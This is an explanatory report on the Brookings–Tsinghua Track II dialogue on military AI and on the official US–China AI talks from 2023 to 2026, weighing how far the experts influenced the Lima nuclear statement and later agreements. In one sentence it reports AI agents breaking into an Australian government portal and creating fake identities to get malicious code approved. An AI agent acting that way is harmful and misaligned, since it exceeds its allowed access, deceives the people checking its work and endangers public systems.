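# The Brookings–Tsinghua Track II dialogue and the official US–China government talks on AI

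## The experts' dialogue and how it works

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. Four years after the first meeting, the two governments agreed to hold their own AI talks, and some of the experts see a link between the unofficial talks and the official ones.

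Track I talks are official talks between governments, conducted by serving officials. Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in such talks with Chinese experts, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that their appeal is that people can be candid about things their governments may be unable to discuss. R. David Edelman, a former official on the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, added in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about whatever the experts come up with. Being free to adopt or drop an idea is convenient for governments, but it also makes influence hard to trace, since officials who borrow an idea need not credit anyone.

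A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting, and the two sides' readouts can differ. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both readouts of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese wrote of continuing a dialogue on AI.

The official talks so far, in brief:

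- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to set up government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first meeting.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (the Lima statement).
- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi agree to launch government talks on AI.
- September 2026, Washington: the two governments agree on a further exchange and on a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents (the incident channel).

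Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* gives the Woodside date, and Xu and Sun's *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (2024) gives the Geneva date. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the Beijing agreement.

### How it began

Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). He recalled that around 2018, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which many had expected to be among the hardest tasks for a machine, and it seemed reasonable to worry about military uses next. Meserole feared a pattern familiar from earlier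 arms races, in which one state invests heavily, its rival responds in kind, and with no communication between them the buildup can end in a conflict that neither wanted.

He also chose to start with two countries instead of many because, in his reading of nuclear history, useful norms formed first between the two leading powers and then spread to other countries. He hoped that AI norms might spread the same way.

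In July 2019, Tsinghua hosted its annual World Peace Forum in Beijing, where CISS, which had been studying AI and security since 2018, held a special session on AI governance. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalls that people from Brookings approached Fu Ying, the center's chairperson, afterwards and asked whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing that October.

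Fu, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, led the early rounds with John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan. They described those rounds in a pair of essays in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). By January 2025, Colin Kahl, undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden, had headed the American delegation for about two years. Xiao remained a central figure on the Chinese side, and Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke alongside Kahl at a round in Dubai.

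Two private organizations, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, funded the dialogue. Fu and Allen also list both as organizers. At the January 2025 event, Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, summed up the aim of his funding as "no harm to citizens". Brookings stressed at the same event that it is independent of its donors.

*Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, defines Track II as contact between private citizens or groups of them. The Chinese team fits this definition only loosely. The roster in CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024) lists many university professors, but also two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and it ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". According to Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, both think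 tanks also kept in touch with their governments by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments.

### The rounds

The second round took place in Munich in February 2020, and the third took place online that October because of the pandemic. Each of the first three rounds lasted a day. Allen lists four questions that participants discussed: whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how human oversight could keep the use of force proportionate, what data nobody should tamper with or use to train such weapons, and what part the two countries should play in building international norms.

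When travel resumed, the teams met in third countries. They held their ninth round in Munich on 18 February 2024, and Kahl counted 11 rounds by January 2025. The twelfth was in Munich in February 2025 and the thirteenth in Dubai that November. The fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, had more than 40 participants, according to CISS (2026). Xiao and colleagues still counted 14 rounds in June 2026. Xiao and Zhu say the teams met twice a year even when relations were at their worst, which roughly matches the record of nine rounds in a little over four years and five more in the next two.

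The dialogue's focus has changed over that time. Fu and Allen wrote about weapons that choose targets badly. At the thirteenth round in Dubai (2025), according to CISS's account, the experts sorted AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently.

### Privacy, memos and war games

The two teams agreed at the outset to stay out of public view. They kept their discussions and findings confidential for a little over a year, until Fu and Allen's essays came out in December 2020. Meserole remembers it as a few years. He thinks the confidentiality took the pressure off. He also considers the dinners and side conversations important, though he admits how basic that sounds.

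Before each of the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on how they understood a topic. Meserole considers the memos on failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong, the most useful. He reasons that American planners may believe their Chinese counterparts do not know how unreliable these systems can be and so are fielding them without safeguards. The Americans would then have an incentive to cut corners themselves to avoid falling behind. Chinese planners can reason the same way. A memo in which the other side correctly lists the failure modes removes the basis for that belief. Meserole says these memos gave participants an answer to people at home who wanted to rush military AI into service.

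It is less clear how much that answer revealed about what either military was building, because the memos showed only what a few dozen experts understood. At the January 2025 event, a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution and designed them for the dialogue, replied that nobody on the panel could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the American team was still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

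Schneider's contribution began with short hypothetical cases, because there were few real incidents to study and discussion of official positions tended to follow a script. The cases covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, and AI in connection with nuclear use, which the teams were able to discuss on the first attempt. Xiao and Zhu add autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

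She deliberately left the countries in the scenario unnamed. Because readers could not tell whether the weapon that misfired was American or Chinese, nobody had to begin by defending their own side, and everyone could ask how either country would keep the accident from escalating. The two sides took turns writing the cases. Schneider found the choice of subject itself informative, because each team wrote about what worried it most, and their worries differed.

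DefenseScoop describes the same device in what appears to be a separate series of US–China talks, which Shanahan attended. The countries were called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one case, an algorithm malfunctions and one country's weapon kills the other's pilot. The participants soon saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe it was an accident. Because there seems to have been a second series, an idea that reached officials from unofficial talks need not have come from Brookings and Tsinghua.

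When the teams met in person, Schneider could move from cases to games, in which Americans and Chinese sat on the same team. They worked through a conventional war in which an AI-enabled mistake threatened to escalate the fighting. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese side, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone kept returning to the need for a human in the loop. Some of that agreement came from the design of the games, because Schneider chose to focus on dangers that both countries share rather than on competition. She called her own account of what games can do "pretty optimistic", but also said that they exposed misperceptions and disagreements between the two sides.

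### The glossary

Early on, the experts noticed that they were using the same words for different things, so they set up a working group on terminology. CISS reports that its experts proposed 64 terms and Brookings' experts 42, and that the two sides reached a joint interpretation of 25. Xiao says the experts were encouraged that the five recognized nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

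The two teams published separate glossaries in August 2024. The American experts wrote Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese experts wrote CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, describes them as a single "shared glossary", and Forrest also spoke of a common one. The teams had decided against looking for a lowest common denominator. Instead, each wrote its own definitions, drawing on its government's publications where it could, so that readers could compare them. The American experts state that none of their definitions is official.

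The phrase "meaningful human control" is an example of what the comparison can reveal. It is common in debates about autonomous weapons, and everyone can support it.

| | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Where the term comes from | A primer by two American scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre | Scholars' papers; "not an official military term" |
| What the human does | Makes an informed, conscious decision about using the weapon | Confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
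| What else it takes | Enough information to judge whether the action is lawful; a tested weapon and trained operators | No exclusive reliance on the judgment of sensors or of the weapon itself |

The American experts describe the quality of a decision, and much of what they require happens before the fighting starts, in design, testing and training. The Chinese experts describe checkpoints during the mission. Read literally, the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a trained officer launches a well-tested munition into an area she knows contains only enemy tanks, and the munition then picks out the tanks by itself. It could meet the American definition but fails the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before the strike. Now suppose a poorly tested system shows a soldier a target on a screen and waits for him to press a button. His confirmation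 arguably satisfies the Chinese definition, but he may know far too little to satisfy the American one.

Members of the dialogue have seen the second problem themselves. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson offers a framework for thinking about crises that military AI might cause, and Kahl and Sun Chenghao of CISS respond to it. Sun warns that in many systems humans only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene. Two governments could therefore both promise human control and mean different things by it. Xu quotes Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined through the terminology group in 2023, on the purpose of the exercise: "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

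Later additions to the glossary reflect the dialogue's shift from weapons to wider risks. At the twelfth round, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them. Their definitions of "loss of control," which was added later, are closer. The American experts define it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives nearly the same definition but also includes a system that fails to pursue the objectives humans intended. Such a system counts as a loss of control even if its operators can still switch it off. The difference would matter in deciding which incidents one government should report to the other.

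### What held the work back

Participants have acknowledged the dialogue's limits. Xiao believes it met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts themselves, but she said in January 2025 that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". She also said that more sanctions made the talks harder. Xiao and Zhu write that discussion advanced "haltingly" as trust declined, and that military confrontation and competition over technology made it less certain that the two countries could agree on confidence-building measures. The teams also could not agree on how to define the difference between autonomy and intelligence in a weapon.

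Edelman says mutual interest has kept the meetings going, mainly a shared fear of an accidental conflict. He does not claim that the governments ever trusted each other. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and takes part in the dialogue, describes the pace as jagged, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then one that makes a lot of progress.

The pandemic put a stop to the teams' dinners and side conversations for a time. Meserole thinks they were lucky to have come to know one another in person before they had to meet online.

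## What the governments' own records show, 2023 to 2026

The governments' records are the first place to look for signs that the experts influenced the official talks. Most of these records are readouts, which are fairly reliable on dates, delegations and agreed wording, but much less reliable on how a meeting went or where an idea came from.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to establish government talks on AI. The Chinese side announced the agreement in a short item on that subject alone, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), published by the state news agency Xinhua. The item gave no date for the talks and no topic more specific than AI.

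The American side was more specific about the subject. After Biden's news conference that evening, Chalfant's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (2023) reported that the two countries would "begin expert discussions" on the safety and risks of AI. Six months later, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gave the same purpose, to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety".

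Both governments sent serving officials to the talks, so this was a Track I channel rather than an officially endorsed Track II one. The phrase "expert discussions" leaves this unclear, because it would also fairly describe what Brookings and Tsinghua had been doing since 2019.

Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first formal talks on AI. Before the talks, American officials stressed that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation.

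### Geneva, May 2024

The officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

The Chinese readout, which the website Geopolitechs translated, also lists the agencies that took part. The Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the Foreign Ministry, the ministries for science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed anyone from its defense ministry, although the experts' dialogue had begun with weapons and spent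 years on them.

PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse of AI' by China* reported that the Americans used the meeting to raise China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese objected to Washington's "restrictions and pressure". The Americans did not publish details of the alleged misuse. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, written two years later, suggests that they probably meant surveillance technology, disinformation and human rights, and that the Chinese complaint covered export controls on AI chips. China also wanted the United Nations to lead the governance of AI, which the United States did not directly endorse.

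Both governments described the meeting favorably. The Americans called it "candid and constructive". The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). They issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

Ryan Hass was much more critical of the meeting when he spoke on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. He called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. He added that the Biden administration tried such a dialogue only once.

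Hass had left government years earlier and did not explain how he knew. He also has a reason to stress preparation, since helping officials prepare is one of the main things a Track II dialogue can offer. Still, the public record gives his account some support. The White House had announced talks on "risk and safety", whereas the Chinese readout also covers global governance, economic development and American restrictions. Geopolitechs sees a similar mismatch in the delegations. It infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, because the Chinese put a regional department in charge instead of the offices that usually negotiate on AI. The Americans sent technology and security specialists and seem to have wanted a narrower channel for managing risks. Talks between those two delegations could well have been candid without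 producing any results.

### Lima, November 2024

The most important sentence in the official record came six months later, at Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. According to the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...".

That sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph on AI, between a sentence on AI safety and international cooperation and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the connection explicit at a White House briefing in Lima. He called the sentence an important statement about where AI and nuclear doctrine meet, and said the two countries had never made it before.

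When reporters asked Sullivan how urgent the danger was, he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about a longer-term problem, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He presented the statement as a basic principle to start from, because "you need to start somewhere". On this account, the statement mattered more because it showed that the two countries could agree than because it stopped something either was about to do.

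The Lima statement is a modest commitment. It is one sentence in a summary of a meeting, not a treaty or a signed text, though Sullivan called it an agreement. It does not define human control or give either government a way to check what the other is doing. Sullivan said that he was not predicting further steps and that it would be up to China whether to take them. Asked whether Trump, who was about to return to office, would carry out the agreement, he said the incoming team had given no assurances.

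The wording also leaves out much of military AI, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not the systems that inform it. For example, an AI system could misread satellite data and report incoming missiles, and a second system might then rank the possible responses and recommend an immediate strike. The president has a few minutes, cannot check either system, and gives the order. Both governments could claim to have kept their word because a human made the decision, even though it rested almost entirely on what the AI systems supplied. Sun Chenghao's warning about humans who give only formal approval is especially relevant here, because the president may not have time to do more.

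A ban on AI in early warning or decision support would have been much harder to agree on. Militaries have reasons to want faster and better analysis of warning data, and neither side could easily verify how the other was using the software. The narrow wording let the presidents affirm a principle without settling these issues.

### From Busan to Washington, 2025 and 2026

Official AI talks did not resume in the first year after Trump's return, although he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the American government was lukewarm about AI safety talks in this period, and most negotiations over AI focused on chip exports and access to computing power.

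On 19 May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed, during Trump's visit to Beijing that month, to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted at the time that the White House had not formally announced it. Trump had confirmed only that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while competing, but that he wanted some.

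Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In the same interview, he brought up the rapid progress of American models, naming Anthropic's Mythos.

The officials in charge had changed too. In an analysis of the new dialogue, Fudan University cites Reuters reporting that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues. The trade teams were a practical choice because they met often and had a working relationship. Fudan therefore expected the talks to focus more on trade questions such as export controls. The change also matters for tracing influence, because experts who had built contacts among diplomats and defense officials would not necessarily know Treasury officials.

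In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. It seems to have been part of a round of trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss the economy, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI talks only in its last sentence.

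Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced much more. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, in texts that ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
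| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. Neither side's account of Geneva suggests that officials agreed on shared wording for that meeting. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not limit the talks to systems smarter than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so either Xi's officials did not consider themselves bound by that agreement or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

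Chinese records differ on whether the dialogue was new. The State Council wrote of establishing one, whereas Xi told Trump during the visit that the two sides could "continue AI dialogue". A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson offered to maintain exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", the name used in the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese state media had used the same name for the Geneva talks. Beijing apparently saw the new talks as a continuation of the Biden-era talks, but the White House announcement does not connect the two.

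The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement, but they have published very little about how it will work. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

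The governments also had strong reasons to act that had nothing to do with unofficial talks. In the weeks before the summit, researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of several leading companies called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it would require cooperation with China. AI agents had also recently broken into an Australian government portal and created fake identities to get malicious code approved. Trump dismissed the fears of catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy", and Chinese leaders initially criticized Amodei's warnings too. Even so, both governments came to the summit under pressure to show they were acting, and a warning channel was a fairly easy way to do so. This pressure cannot explain the decision in May to start talks, but it may help explain the timing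 of the channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The next exchange was due in November, when Trump would be in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the presidents' meeting to advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

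Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described it in three ways, saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

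The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last would cover only the decision to begin an operation and could leave the choice of target to the drone. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "control", since a human who receives a notification is involved in some sense. But even the narrowest version would go well beyond Lima if both governments accepted it, because it applies to conventional as well as nuclear forces.

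It is not clear from the governments' own records that Xi and Trump agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions, though it does report that the two sides agreed at the same meeting to draw up an action plan for the relationship. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. For now, the evidence for the military agreement is mainly an interview with one American official.

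There is also no clear sign that the dialogue itself met in November. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent described a separate session, a delegation or a document. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, and Bessent's speech beforehand is consistent with that. Neither account suggests that the two sides shared testing practices or that the incident channel had begun to operate. The long-running dispute over technology also continued. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of major economies.

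### Whether the records mention Track II

The Chinese readouts of Geneva and Shenzhen, the American readout of Lima, and the AI passages that the two governments published in September 2026 do not mention Brookings, Tsinghua or a Track II dialogue. Given the deniability that Edelman described, this is weak evidence against the dialogue's influence on the official talks.

When officials did comment on the origins of an agreement, they credited the work of other officials. In The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden attributed the results of the Woodside meeting as a whole to months of "high-level diplomacy". The Lima readout describes its AI commitments as building on "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI". This almost certainly refers to the Geneva talks, since the White House had used the same two adjectives for them. The readout also credits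 the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations.

In Lima, a reporter noted that China had recently declined to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that, as he described it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. He asked whether Beijing's position had changed, and how. Sullivan said that he could not speak to China's decision-making. When pressed on whether the negotiations had changed China's position, he answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Kahl has since linked the Lima statement to the experts' dialogue.

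## What participants say about their influence

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and similar talks have made very different claims about their influence. The most modest is that unofficial talks prepared the ground for official ones. A stronger claim is that such talks put AI on the presidents' agenda at Woodside, and the strongest is that the experts' work led to the principle that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima.

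### Preparing the ground

Chinese participants mostly make modest claims about their influence. Three months before the Geneva meeting, Sun and Liu (2024) wrote in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* that existing channels had laid "an important foundation" for talks between the governments. Both worked at Tsinghua's CISS, and they named its dialogue with Brookings as one of the earlier ones on AI. They also credited government discussions at the United Nations, the G20 and the first AI Safety Summit in Britain.

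Sun was just as careful two years later. In his essay for the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he wrote that unofficial talks build a consensus among experts "that can eventually support official talks". He praised the Lima statement but did not credit the dialogue with it. Xiao had explained the work similarly in January 2025, saying that governments might not be ready to discuss these issues directly, so scholars should do the research beforehand.

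This claim is believable but hard to test, because almost any earlier conversation helps prepare for later talks in some sense. The Geneva meeting is one of the few ways to check it. The experts had been talking for four and a half years by then, yet Hass thought the officials arrived unprepared. If he is right, either the experts' preparation had not reached the two delegations or it was not what they needed.

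### Putting AI on the agenda

In May 2024, a former American official told DefenseScoop anonymously that without Track II dialogues, AI probably would not have been among the Woodside summit's seven "deliverables", the results that officials prepare for leaders to announce. The former official said AI is so complicated that somebody first has to "set the table" and make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders.

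The former official was about to attend a meeting in Thailand. The meeting was almost certainly part of a different series, run by the American think tank CNAS and INHR, an American organization that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes as an "expert-convening policy nonprofit". INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* says that their dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand that same month. The former official had named biological and chemical weapons as the next theme. CNAS also lists the DefenseScoop article among its press coverage.

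The Americans going to Thailand wanted to finish a set of standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published that December, also covers this subject. It summarizes 22 testing practices, one of which calls for standards on investigating "high consequence incidents".

This series has a wider membership than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, including experts from India, Russia and several European countries. It also has a different funder, Founders Pledge. The organizers mention neither Brookings nor CISS in their recommendations. There may also have been a third channel. Shanahan recalled that around 2020 the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization, produced a draft code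 for military AI after two years of consultations with Chinese, American and other experts. It is not clear whether this was the code Shanahan recalled.

The former official spoke of "Track 2 dialogues" in the plural, which could include the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but did not name an official whom the experts had persuaded or a paper that had reached the White House. The claim about Woodside is therefore not evidence about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue in particular.

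Sullivan's account leaves out the experts. In Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he says that he and his Chinese counterpart "teed up" the proposal for AI talks for their two presidents. Both accounts could be true, since Sullivan's staff may have listened to the experts before advising him. But the US government had other reasons to raise the subject. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) noted that Biden had already made AI a signature issue and was promoting global norms for its military use. According to CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a national commission on AI had recommended in March 2021 that the Pentagon talk to the Chinese military about AI and crisis stability.

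### The nuclear principle

At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl said that one area of agreement to emerge from the experts' dialogue was "the aim to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions". He was "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had "endorsed this principle" in Lima.

In Kahl's account, the experts agreed before the presidents did. He did not say when the experts agreed, how either president might have learned of their agreement, or that it affected them. The word "endorsed" suggests a connection, but presidents can endorse a principle they got elsewhere. These were brief opening remarks, so Kahl may have known more than he said.

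Forrest, the dialogue's funder, spoke next and claimed much more influence for it. He described the presidents' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as progress and said "it came from the publication of a common glossary". He said he was proud of the teams "for making this happen".

The dates make this unlikely, at least if Forrest meant it literally. Sullivan has variously said that the Lima statement took nearly a year and more than a year to negotiate. Either way, the governments were already negotiating when the glossaries came out in August 2024. The presidents also had no common text to draw on, only what the Brookings edition calls "parallel glossaries". Forrest may have meant the years of discussion behind the glossaries, which would fit the dates better, but he gave no example of how those discussions affected the negotiations.

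Washington did not need the experts to suggest the principle, either. Chhabra, the lead American in Geneva, said in June 2024 that keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions was "long-stated U.S. policy". Before the Geneva talks, Breaking Defense reported that China seemed receptive to the idea and that outside experts saw it as a likely point of agreement. If the dialogue made a difference, it probably helped persuade Beijing to agree or showed Washington that Beijing might agree.

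According to The Washington Times (2024), Chhabra disclosed that the Chinese had rejected such limits in Geneva. This is the newspaper's paraphrase. In its direct quotes, he says only that all countries should sign up to the principle. Even so, whatever the Chinese experts had accepted by May 2024, their government was apparently not yet ready to accept it in official talks.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) gives two reasons why the negotiation was slow. The Chinese were wary of American proposals to reduce risk in general, and Beijing did not want to differ from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Experts could have helped with the first problem by convincing their Chinese counterparts that the proposal was not a trick, but it is harder to see what they could have done about Russia. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable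 and wants them to continue, but he says there is "no substitute" for talks between governments and does not credit the experts with the Lima text.

A rival explanation gives the dialogue an even smaller role. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government already favored human control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Brookings published their commentary, which shows that Kahl's account is not the institution's official position. Their view is compatible with a long negotiation, because a government can follow a policy for years and still refuse to declare it alongside a rival. But they do not explain how they know what the governments negotiated.

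The May 2026 newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue* instead credits the official talks, stating that the 2024 Geneva dialogue "produced" the nuclear agreement later that year. Like Kahl's account, it shows only that one event came before the other. Sullivan writes that Geneva produced no significant results, though it helped the two sides identify risks that needed more work.

Nearly all of these people have a stake in how influential the dialogue appears. Kahl led the American delegation, Forrest paid for the dialogue, and the former official who spoke to DefenseScoop was describing their own work. Sullivan has the opposite incentive, because giving the experts more credit leaves less for his diplomacy. Kahl's account is more credible than Forrest's because it is more restrained, but it is also less informative.

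The most useful account would come from a Chinese official who worked on the Lima text, since Beijing was the side that changed its position. No such account seems to be public. The Chinese experts who have written about Lima did not negotiate it, and they may find it awkward to claim they influenced their president.

### How an idea could reach officials

Transfer is the movement of an idea, a text or a person from an unofficial dialogue into official policy. Participants and organizers have described several ways it can happen, but the most detailed descriptions come from dialogues other than the Brookings–Tsinghua one.

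The simplest way for former officials to influence policy is to talk to people they used to work with. The former official in DefenseScoop said that he or Shanahan could "debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same at home. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has the right people for this, including Kahl, Hass and Edelman, but none of them has publicly described a conversation that changed a policy. Former officials also bring ideas from government into the dialogue. An American who brings up human control of nuclear weapons at a Track II meeting may just be explaining his old department's existing position.

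Formal briefings are easier to trace. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. For the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, the only comparable evidence is Xiao and Zhu's mention of official observers and summary reports. They do not name the departments that received the reports or say what the reports recommended. Any effect of a Pentagon briefing on the Geneva talks would also have been indirect, because the American delegation there came from other agencies.

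Some dialogues give participants direct access to the other side's government. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* reports that in October 2025, American experts attending a security dialogue in Guizhou also met senior Chinese officials. These meetings show that Beijing is willing to hear from American experts in person, but they don't show that it heard from the Brookings team.

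Published papers are the easiest route of influence to document but the hardest to connect to a decision, because officials could have read the glossaries, or the article that Hass and Kahl published through Brookings in April 2024, without telling anyone. The CNAS summary of testing practices came out after the Lima meeting, so at least its final text could not have shaped the statement from that meeting.

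On the Chinese side, it is sometimes hard to separate experts from the government. At official UN consultations on military AI in June 2026, Xiao presented China's understanding of key terms, drawing on government documents and official positions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva*. She was clearly in a position to carry ideas between scholars and officials, but on that occasion she was conveying the government's ideas to others. Her delegation also held separate Track II meetings with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue on the final day. An idea from one of these groups can therefore reach Beijing through another, which makes its origin even harder to trace.

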